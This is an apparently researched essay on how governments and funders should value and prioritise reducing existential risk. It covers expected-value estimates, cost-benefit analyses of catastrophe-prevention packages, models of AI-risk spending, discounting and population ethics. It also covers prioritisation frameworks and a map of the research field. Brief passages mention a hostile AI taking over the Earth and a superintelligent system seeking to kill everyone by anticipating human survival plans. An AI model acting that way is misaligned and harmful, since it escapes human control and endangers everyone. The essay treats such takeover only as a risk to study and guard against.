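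Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. He also gives a higher estimate of 10^52 or more possible lives, which assumes that future minds run on computers and spread through space.

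The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. Given these assumptions, reducing existential risk does more good than almost anything else. This leads to maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, since there are other moral aims. Maxipok differs from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so people following maximin would act as if extinction were imminent and enjoy the time they had left.

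People can also oppose extinction without counting future lives. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, an article based on an interview with the Cambridge philosopher, mentions the suffering of those who would die, a debt to earlier generations who worked for posterity, and the possibility that there is no other intelligent life in the universe. These are good reasons to care about extinction, but they don't determine how much to spend on preventing it.

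### Counting people alive today

The American judge Richard Posner argued in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending a lot to avoid such disasters. Shulman and Thornley make the same kind of argument in detail for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

Their calculation starts from the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay 1,180 dollars to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay 11.8 million dollars to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. The US Department of Transportation used 11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about 7 to 16.5 million dollars. American agencies base their estimates mainly on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and the estimates rise with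 prices and incomes.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than 400 billion dollars and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. By a global catastrophe they mean one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. Each American's risk of dying would then fall by at least five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that would prevent 181,500 expected deaths.

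| | Cautious assumptions | Central assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected American deaths prevented | 181,500 | 181,500 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Total value | $1.27 trillion | $2.14 trillion |
| Discount rate, over ten years | 7% a year | 3% a year |
| Value today | $646 billion | $1.59 trillion |

The package passes a cost-benefit test under either set of assumptions, even without counting benefits to people in other countries. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and counting only them, the cautious estimate of the benefit is still 517 billion dollars.

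The weakest number is the 0.1 percentage points by which the package is supposed to cut the risk. Shulman and Thornley base it on a thought experiment rather than on evidence about each measure. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that, for all we know, could be ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Using mostly Ord's estimates, they put the risk at about 1.85 per cent per decade, so the package has to remove only about a twentieth of it. An official who put the risk at 0.2 per cent would have to believe that the package halves it to accept the 0.1-point figure. However, the package would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points on the cautious assumptions and 0.025 on the central ones, so this official could still support it if it removed about a third of the risk in the first case or an eighth in the second.

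A government could justify Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures without any opinion about human extinction. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the risk is 1 per cent a year, and reducing it by a fifth is worth 32 billion dollars a year. The proposed measures cost less than that.

### How much to spend on AI risk

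The economist Charles Jones works out how much a country should spend on a single danger before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. In the model from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. The main assumptions are:

- The risk is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything to reduce it.
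- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth 10 million dollars, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. The figure is so high because, at 10 million dollars per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent, but does not claim that this was the right amount.

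Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different ones, such as a risk from 0 to 2 per cent. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs, and zero in almost all the rest, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of American GDP at more than 310 billion dollars a year. The baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP if Jones also counts a future population as large as today's and values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American today.

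These results depend heavily on how well spending works, which nobody has measured. If spending a year's GDP removed only 20 per cent of the removable risk instead of 50, the best level of spending would fall to 7.2 per cent of GDP, and if it removed 10 per cent, the best level would be zero. Shulman and Thornley allow up to 10 billion dollars for AI safety and governance over a decade, about a three-hundredth of what Jones's 1 per cent of GDP would provide in that time. Their figure covers work that people already know how to do, whereas Jones assumes that more spending will always buy more safety. A finance ministry should probably treat the larger figure as a reason to look for more good projects, since it could not spend 310 billion dollars a year well on the existing ones.

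### What if the danger never ends?

Bostrom's calculation assumes that if humanity survives the present danger, it will live out its billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what happens if every later century is just as dangerous.

Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

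v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after, which adds up to v/r. So the gain is:

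fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20 per cent adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, while halving a risk of 2 per cent adds only 1 point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both gains equal 0.5v, or half a century's worth of value. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's worth.

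This greatly reduces Bostrom's result. With a billion people alive at a time, v is a billion lives. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting it by a millionth of a percentage point saves about 50 lives in expectation, instead of 100 million.

Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction is likely should value preventing it less than they usually do. Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of prevention, but not enough to overturn this conclusion. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when the risk is 20 per cent and 50 centuries when it is 0.2 per cent. Without growth, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

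The best reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between gaining the power to destroy themselves and learning to control it. Thorstad agrees that the argument could then hold, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 per cent per century until the danger passes.

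| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to do a lot to stay alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

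One suggested reason the risk might fall is that richer societies spend more on safety, as they have done with some kinds of pollution. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology more than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct one towards it. Settling other planets would protect humanity from supervolcanoes, but probably not from a hostile AI that had already taken over the Earth. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a large omission, since many people who expect high risk also expect very powerful AI.

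Choosing one model and ignoring the rest is also a problem. Suppose we think there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity, if it survives two dangerous centuries, will be safe enough to last ten million more centuries. If so, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would raise the chance of reaching that safe period by 1.6 percentage points, which would be worth 160,000 centuries. Multiplying by 1 in 1,000 still leaves 160 centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* adds that, even if the danger never ends, advanced technology might create vast amounts of welfare before humanity dies out.

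Thorstad's model therefore shows that the enormous numbers come from a belief about the distant future with little evidence for it, though this doesn't refute Bostrom. If someone gives that belief a 1 in a billion chance of being true instead of 1 in 1,000, it adds almost nothing to their estimate of the value of reducing risk. Even fv is large by ordinary standards, since removing a hundredth of this century's risk is worth a year of life for everyone on Earth.

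### Very small probabilities

Many people distrust any argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs everything else. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving them is worth more, in expectation, than saving a million people for certain. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trades "fanaticism".

One way to avoid it is to put an upper limit on how good any outcome can be, so that some chances are too small to be worth a given cost. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that this has strange effects. If happy lives anywhere count towards the limit, the value of saving humanity depends on how well people lived in ancient societies and whether there are happy aliens.

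Longtermists can also deny that the probabilities are tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Most of the extinction risk estimates given above are not tiny either. But this only partly answers the objection, because even if the risk is 10 per cent, a donor may change it by only one part in a billion.

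Governments are in a better position because they can make a bigger difference. A 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is larger than the 1 in 10,000 risks that economists often use to estimate the value of a statistical life. But a road-safety programme that removes a 1 in 10,000 risk for each of millions of people will almost certainly save some of their lives, whereas Shulman and Thornley's package might well prevent no global catastrophe, and a minister would still have to defend it.

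### Discounting

Economists usually give benefits less weight the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a billion deaths in 500 years count for about as much as 380 deaths today, so the far future barely affects the calculation.

Economists discount future benefits partly because people in the future may be richer and money invested now will grow. But some economists also apply "pure time preference", counting a benefit for less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this, since it is hard to see why a person's death should matter less because it happens later.

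A better reason to discount is that future people may never exist. In a 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the possibility of extinction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average, and at 0.01 per cent it would last 10,000. If both rates are equally credible, the expected duration is 5,500 years, equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* uses this point against Thorstad, because the lower rate accounts for most of the expected duration and gives the future much more value.

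Discounting makes much less difference to the argument based on benefits to people alive today, because those benefits come soon. Even at 7 per cent a year, a benefit ten years away keeps about half its value.

### People who will never exist

Extinction would prevent an enormous number of births, but it is not obvious that this harms anyone. According to person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for some particular person. People who are never born are not worse off, so on these views the 10^16 lives do not count towards the value of preventing extinction. *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* says that the importance of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future.

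The standard reply to person-affecting views is Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up a natural resource, and life in 200 years is much worse as a result. Its policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 200 years would never have been born under a different policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them. On a strict person-affecting view, there would therefore be nothing wrong with the policy, a conclusion most people find very hard to accept.

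But adding up everyone's welfare has its own problem. For any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would count as better, because its total welfare is greater. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and never found a theory that avoided both problems.

Officials do not have to settle this before funding a vaccine programme, because even on a person-affecting view, the deaths of everyone alive at the time still count. Today that would be more than eight billion people.

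### Is survival the only thing that matters?

*Beyond Existential Risk* makes a different argument against maxipok. It accepts that the far future matters enormously, but denies that reducing existential risk is the only important way to improve it.

In its main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero. But this government would be more authoritarian and less culturally diverse, permanently making the future 5 per cent less valuable. The expected value is therefore 99 per cent of what a safe and free future would be worth without the world government, and 95 per cent with it. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although that is the worse choice, because the rule counts only existential catastrophes and a 5 per cent loss is too small to be one.

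Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or about equally good. Bostrom suggested that this may be roughly true, because any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually improve until it was close to ideal. But the Forethought paper argues that an immortal dictator could learn what was morally right and not care. Different groups might also divide space, some using their share well and others wasting it, so the future could end up anywhere between terrible and ideal.

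Smaller improvements could last, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. The paper therefore recommends that longtermists work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, such as what rights digital minds should have or who gets to own resources in space.

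This is a convincing objection to treating maxipok as a strict rule, though Bostrom never treated it as one. The alternative may be no easier to use, because the 5 per cent is invented and people who agree that extinction would be terrible may disagree completely about which institutions would make the future better. The example is still useful to governments, whatever they think about the far future, because people alive today would also lose freedom under the world government.

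### What a government can accept without longtermism

A government that gives no special weight to the far future can still accept the cost-benefit argument that it should fund measures against catastrophe whenever they save its citizens' lives at a price it would pay elsewhere. Thorstad agrees that benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some of this work. A critic of Shulman and Thornley's package would have to show that the risk is much smaller than they think or that the measures would not work.

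Such a government would have somewhat different priorities from a longtermist one. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5 per cent, but the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 per cent, so preventing nuclear war is a very good way to save people alive today but a less effective way to protect the far future. Refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild civilisation would do much more for the far future, but they would save hardly anyone now living.

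Cost-benefit analysis could still justify government spending on refuges, because it can include what citizens would pay for a cause they believe in, even if they gain nothing themselves. The US Department of Justice, for example, has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

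Such a government cannot accept that almost any sacrifice is worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley warn that a strict longtermist policy could mean higher taxes, cuts to pensions and medical care, and slower development of useful technology, all for tiny reductions in risk. Most voters would reject this, and some critics already accuse the field of imposing its values on everyone else.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it would already justify funding the most effective measures, and each further measure achieves less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other removes only 0.25. This is a reasonable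 forecast of what extra money would achieve, but it won't satisfy someone who accepts the estimate of 10^16 future lives, for whom even 0.25 points would be worth 25 trillion lives.

The public-good problem still limits what smaller countries can do alone. Under the same cautious assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $10 billion to a country of 5 million people, so it could sensibly contribute up to that much to a shared $400 billion package.

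## Which risks and which kinds of work should come first?

A government or foundation that can afford only part of Shulman and Thornley's package has to choose which measures to fund. The size of each risk is a poor guide on its own, because how much good another dollar does also depends on how hard the problem is and how much others already spend on it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

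The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky developed a framework for such choices around 2013, and the Oxford mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt soon turned it into a formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from an organisation that gives careers advice, explains it in detail. It uses three ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
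- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Here are two invented problems:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving all of it | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Importance: lives saved per 1% solved | 10,000 | 1,000 |
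| Tractability: % solved per 1% more spending | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more spending per extra $1 million | 0.1 | 10 |
| Lives saved per extra $1 million, roughly | 100 | 1,000 |

One problem can be ten times larger than another, and the next million dollars can still save ten times as many lives if it goes to the smaller one. This can happen because of diminishing returns. Funders tend to take the best opportunities first, so a field that already has a lot of funding has fewer good ones left.

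B's advantage shrinks as its budget grows. If 1 per cent more spending always solves another 0.1 per cent of the problem, returns are logarithmic, which means each doubling of the budget solves the same share of the problem. B then remains the better use of extra money until its budget reaches 100 million dollars. After that, A should get ten dollars for every dollar to B.

Because problems differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores them on a scale where two extra points mean ten times more. Eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics scores 16 for importance, while identifying all risky asteroids scores 4, which is a million-fold difference. When it adds up the scores for all three factors, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a gap of four points, or 100-fold, but treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call. It doubts its scores when they suggest that some problems are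 10,000 times more pressing than others, because a very high score may be a mistake.

The scores are also easy to manipulate by changing how broadly a problem is defined. "Malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of the larger problem. An official who compares "engineered smallpox" with "climate change" will face the same difficulty.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours version, argues that it gives neglectedness too much weight. The factor is certainly less useful when returns are not logarithmic. If a country needs 100 grain stores, the fiftieth may be as useful as the first, so past spending is a poor guide to the value of the next one. Other projects achieve nothing until they reach a minimum size, as with a satellite that nobody can afford to launch. People may also neglect a problem for a good reason. Few institutes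 work on the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think it very hard to prevent.

Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, but it may vary less than people assume. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that, if returns are logarithmic, few problems are more than 100 times as tractable as others, whereas one problem can easily be 300 times larger than another. Setting aside a much larger problem because it is too hard therefore requires a specific reason, such as the lack of any feasible plan for it.

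### Three chances to prevent extinction

A disaster that kills everyone has to start, grow to a global scale and then reach every group of survivors. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, call the defences at these stages prevention, response and resilience. The probability of extinction from a given risk is:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose c is 50 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 1 per cent, so p is 0.1 per cent. The table shows how p changes if we improve one defence at a time.

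| Factor | p if we halve the factor | p if we cut the factor by 0.5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| c (50%) | 0.05% | 0.099% |
| g (20%) | 0.05% | 0.0975% |
| e (1%) | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Halving any factor halves the risk of extinction, but cutting e by half a percentage point reduces that risk 50 times as much as cutting c by the same amount.

The smallest factor isn't always the best one to work on, since lowering a probability from 1 per cent to 0.5 may be much harder than lowering one from 50 per cent to 49.5. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest looking for the factor we can halve the most times with the money available. A factor close to 100 per cent is often a bad target. For example, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, hardly anything can stop the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and to securing food for afterwards.

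Diminishing returns are a reason to strengthen all three defences. Suppose it costs 10 million dollars to halve c, 20 million to halve g and 40 million to halve e, and that each further halving of the same factor costs twice as much as the last. A funder with 10 million should spend it on prevention. A funder with 170 million could halve c three times, g twice and e once, which would reduce the risk to a sixty-fourth of its original level. Spending 150 million on prevention alone would reduce the risk only to a sixteenth, and the remaining 20 million would not pay for another halving.

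These calculations concern only extinction. In the table's example, the chance of a global catastrophe is c × g, or 10 per cent. Halving c or g reduces that to 5 per cent, but halving e leaves it at 10. A government that mainly wants to protect people alive today should therefore favour prevention and response more than a longtermist would.

The formula also leaves out how defences affect each other. Travel restrictions may slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the airport was too congested for them to use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, a regional war that could never cause extinction may still end the cooperation that countries need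 to stop a pandemic.

### Classifying risks to suit the decision

Bostrom's scheme classifies risks by their consequences, using scope and intensity, as do definitions based on a number of deaths. This helps to decide which risks deserve special attention and how much preventing them is worth, but not what to do about them. Bostrom's scheme puts a permanent dictatorship in the same category as an asteroid that kills everyone, although the two have no remedies in common.

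Classifying risks by cause is more useful than listing hazards for deciding whose behaviour has to change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask whether a danger is natural or man-made, how many people it takes to create it, and whether they foresee or intend the harm. A nuclear war that starts because of a faulty warning system is an accident, which better engineering might prevent. If it grows out of a conventional war, it is a conflict, and diplomacy is more likely to help. A list of hazards would put both under "nuclear war".

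Classifying risks by how they unfold shows where a chain of events could be broken. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts risks by the critical systems they threaten, how they spread and why prevention fails. For example, a pandemic may begin because a country spends too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory has poor safety rules, and these causes need different policies. The scheme can also help a government quickly work out which experts it needs when a new threat appears.

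For people drafting laws or budgets, Liu and colleagues divide many vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. An electricity grid that a solar storm could knock out is a built vulnerability, and engineers can do a lot about it. A lack of coordination between governments is an institutional vulnerability. Public distrust of health authorities is a cultural one, which engineers can do very little about.

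Systemic risk researchers study how a failure in one part of a system can spread until the whole system fails. In March 2021, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Human reactions can make such a shock worse. When food prices rise sharply, some countries restrict exports, which usually raises prices further. Connections between countries help with small shocks but can be dangerous in large ones. The complexity researchers Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare this to tying together 100 ladders leaning against a wall, which makes each ladder less likely to fall but means that if one falls, they all will.

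Responding early matters a great deal in these cascades. If an outbreak doubles every three days, a response that starts 15 days earlier faces 1/32 as many cases. Officials can use this kind of analysis to decide where to put early warning systems, spare capacity and barriers that stop a failure from spreading.

It can also reveal dormant risks. Spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet, but temperatures would rise very quickly if a war later interrupted the spraying. An assessment that covers only present conditions would miss this risk.

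### Single hazards and shared weaknesses

Avin and colleagues point out that an asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Food production that needs little or no sunlight would help in all three cases, so it may deserve more money than specialists in any one of these risks would give it.

Still, covering more hazards may add little to the case for a measure. Suppose the yearly chance of such a famine is 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 from an eruption and 1 in a million from an asteroid. If emergency food is equally effective in all three cases, about 91 per cent of its expected benefit comes from nuclear war. Avin and colleagues themselves warn that relevance to several risks does not automatically make a measure a priority, because its cost and effectiveness also matter.

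There are also good reasons to work on single hazards. Preventing a nuclear war would also save the people the explosions would kill, which food reserves cannot do. Specialists can often measure their progress, too. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids they have yet to find, but it is hard to say how fragile a society still is.

Measures against shared weaknesses can also conflict with each other. Isolation, for example, may keep a pandemic out of an island but leave it short of medicines later. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of regional resilience to seven kinds of catastrophe, found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did well across the widest range, but it would still need trade and international cooperation. A country should therefore check a general measure against each major hazard before funding it.

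### Are better institutions the best defence?

Governments and scientists have to work together well in almost any catastrophe. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, compare better group decision-making to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps the walker keep their balance whatever disturbs it. They cite experiments in which small groups did varied tasks, including negotiation and moral reasoning. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance. How members interacted mattered more than their individual skill.

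*Extinction of the human species* adds that a civilisation that can handle ordinary catastrophes will have more resources, foresight and ability to coordinate when a worse threat appears. This matters most if nobody has identified the greatest dangers yet, because targeted projects can't prepare for those. A Government of Canada foresight paper (2023) reports a related argument that neglecting present problems such as climate change and inequality could damage the institutions needed to deal with later threats.

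However, the experiments are weak evidence about governments, because a small laboratory group shares a task, while ministries and countries often have different goals. Improving government also already gets much more attention than causes such as emergency food, and its effect on extinction risk is nearly impossible to measure. More capable institutions might even develop dangerous technologies faster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it an open question whether the next dollar does more good spent on specific risks or on the underlying conditions.

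A reasonable compromise is to fix known faults in general institutions. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. Separating these two roles is a specific reform whose success people can check, and it could also make the regulation of biotechnology or AI safer.

### When to pay for information first

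Bostrom's case for starting with research depends on whether the results would change what people do. Suppose a ministry can fund only one of two programmes. Programme A would save 1,000 lives. Programme B has a 30 per cent chance of saving 3,000 lives and a 70 per cent chance of saving none, so its expected benefit is 900 lives. Without more information, the ministry should choose A.

Now suppose that a study costing 10 million dollars could establish whether B works. If it does, which has a 30 per cent chance, the ministry would choose B, and otherwise it would choose A:

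0.3 × 3,000 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 1,600 lives

The study uses a tenth of the budget. If this reduces the benefit by a tenth, the ministry can expect to save 1,440 lives, compared with 1,000 if it chooses A immediately. But if B had only a 5 per cent chance of working, the expected total with the study would be 990, and the ministry should skip it. It should also skip the study if waiting for the results would reduce the benefit by a third, because the expected total would then fall from 1,440 to 960.

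The case for acting immediately is strongest when a danger is growing quickly or when a technology will soon be too widespread to change. For some risks, there may also be no decisive evidence until the catastrophe happens. Waiting makes more sense when a measure would be hard to reverse or could cause harm, or when the danger depends on a technology whose design is still unknown.

Often there is no need to choose between tackling a risk and studying it. As 80,000 Hours points out, working on a new problem is a way to find out how solvable it is. For example, a city that monitors its wastewater for a year gets some protection from new pathogens and learns what a national system would cost.

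### How much should go to AI?

Ord attributes most existential risk to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert also attributed most of the risk of global catastrophe to AI, assuming AI advances quickly. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, so there may be little time to act. A safe and powerful AI might also help reduce the other risks, though this is speculative.

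One argument for a broader portfolio is that much of the danger from AI may come through older hazards. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes an 18-month project on AI's effects on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, which concluded that AI changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks. If so, some of the best protection from AI may come from policies that aren't about AI. Tighter controls on dangerous pathogens, for instance, would help whether or not AI had made them easier to engineer.

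*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions spread through connected systems and build up until society collapses. Stronger financial systems and power grids could help against accumulative risks, but they would do much less against an AI that was trying to kill everyone, because it could anticipate people's plans for survival. Anyone who mainly fears a takeover therefore has good reason to prefer work on AI itself.

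Even so, a person who thinks AI is the greatest danger may want some of the money to go to other risks. If returns to spending are logarithmic and all the risks are equally tractable, each risk's share of total spending should be proportional to its size. On Ord's figures, AI would get about 60 per cent. Someone who put the AI risk at 1 per cent but otherwise agreed with Ord would give it about an eighth. A small funder should then support whichever risk is furthest below its proper share, which could be pandemics even for someone who worries most about AI.

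This reasoning applies to everyone's combined spending. 80,000 Hours notes that a large group should usually spread out across several problems, while one person can focus on only one or two. A virologist who wants to reduce existential risk will probably do more good by working in biosecurity than by retraining to work on AI.

### A procedure for a small team

A few officials or researchers could apply all this in a couple of months:

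1. Write down the budget, the period and whose lives count.
2. List about ten hazards. For each, give a range for c, g and e, and name the system whose failure would kill the most people.
3. Look for systems that appear several times and for defences that seem cheap to strengthen. Turn these into perhaps a dozen specific projects, including at least one that repairs a known fault in an institution.
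4. For each project, estimate current spending, including work that people do for other reasons, and how much more the extra money would achieve. Define the problems equally broadly, and treat small differences in the results as ties.
5. Ask what finding would change the order of the leading projects. Pay for a study or a pilot if it could produce that finding before the decision is due and at a small fraction of the budget.
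6. Fund the best project until the next dollar would do more good in another one. Record the reasons, and set a date to review them, because a new technology or a large new funder could change the ranking within a year.

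## What has been researched, and what should a research agenda contain?

Before paying for a study, a ministry or foundation should find out whether someone has already done it. This is unusually hard for existential risk, because the relevant work is spread over many disciplines and much of it never uses the term.

### A map of the field

Jehn, Engler and colleagues made the first systematic map of this research in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and got 3,437 results.

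They sorted the results by bibliographic coupling, which compares reference lists, since two papers that cite the same works are probably about the same subject. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents also cite it. Suppose two papers both cite *The Precipice*, which 300 documents in the collection cite, and an article on seaweed farming, which only four cite. The book adds 1/300 to the strength of the link between the two papers, while the article adds 1/4, or 75 times as much. A program then grouped strongly linked documents into clusters.

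The researchers read the titles and abstracts in each cluster and dropped the irrelevant ones, such as those where "existential risk" meant the threat an illness posed to one patient. About half of the search results shared almost no references with the rest, so the team reviewed those by hand. The 1,105 documents in the final set fell into ten clusters: foundational texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and new biotechnologies.

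The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or roughly 23 per cent a year. Output fell in 2020, except on pandemics, probably because COVID-19 drew researchers away from other topics. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change close behind. Some of these documents mention existential risk only in passing, so the growth partly reflects the spread of the term.

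### Who does the research

Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60 per cent of the publications, and very few live outside the rich countries of the OECD. About 75 per cent of all authors are men, judging by a program that guesses gender from first names. The ten most prolific are all men. Only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology come close to an even split.

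Geography affects which questions people ask. *No Place to Hide?*, the review of regional resilience mentioned above, notes that many of the people who live near active volcanoes are in South-East Asia, Latin America and East Africa, but finds that hardly anyone has studied how well these regions would cope with a very large eruption. Most of the world's volcanoes are unmonitored, and the gap is worst in poor countries.

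In some research clusters, especially food security, a few people write most of the papers. Five articles supporting the same emergency food may therefore all come from one team, and an official who finds them should ask whether anyone outside that team has checked the work.

The field also has no journal of its own. *Futures* publishes many of the foundational texts and *AI & Society* much of the work on AI, but neither covers the whole field. Jehn and colleagues suggest founding an open-access journal but concede that the field may be too small to support one. Publishing in other disciplines' journals might also bring in more new people than a dedicated journal would.

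### What a keyword search misses

Nuclear war did not form a cluster, although scientists have studied it since 1945. They built their own field long before anyone spoke of existential risk, and they rarely cite the newer literature. The search missed, for example, a well-known 2022 study of how soot from a nuclear war would affect the world's food supply. It even missed an article Jehn co-wrote on seaweed as food after a nuclear war, because the article never mentions existential or global catastrophic risk.

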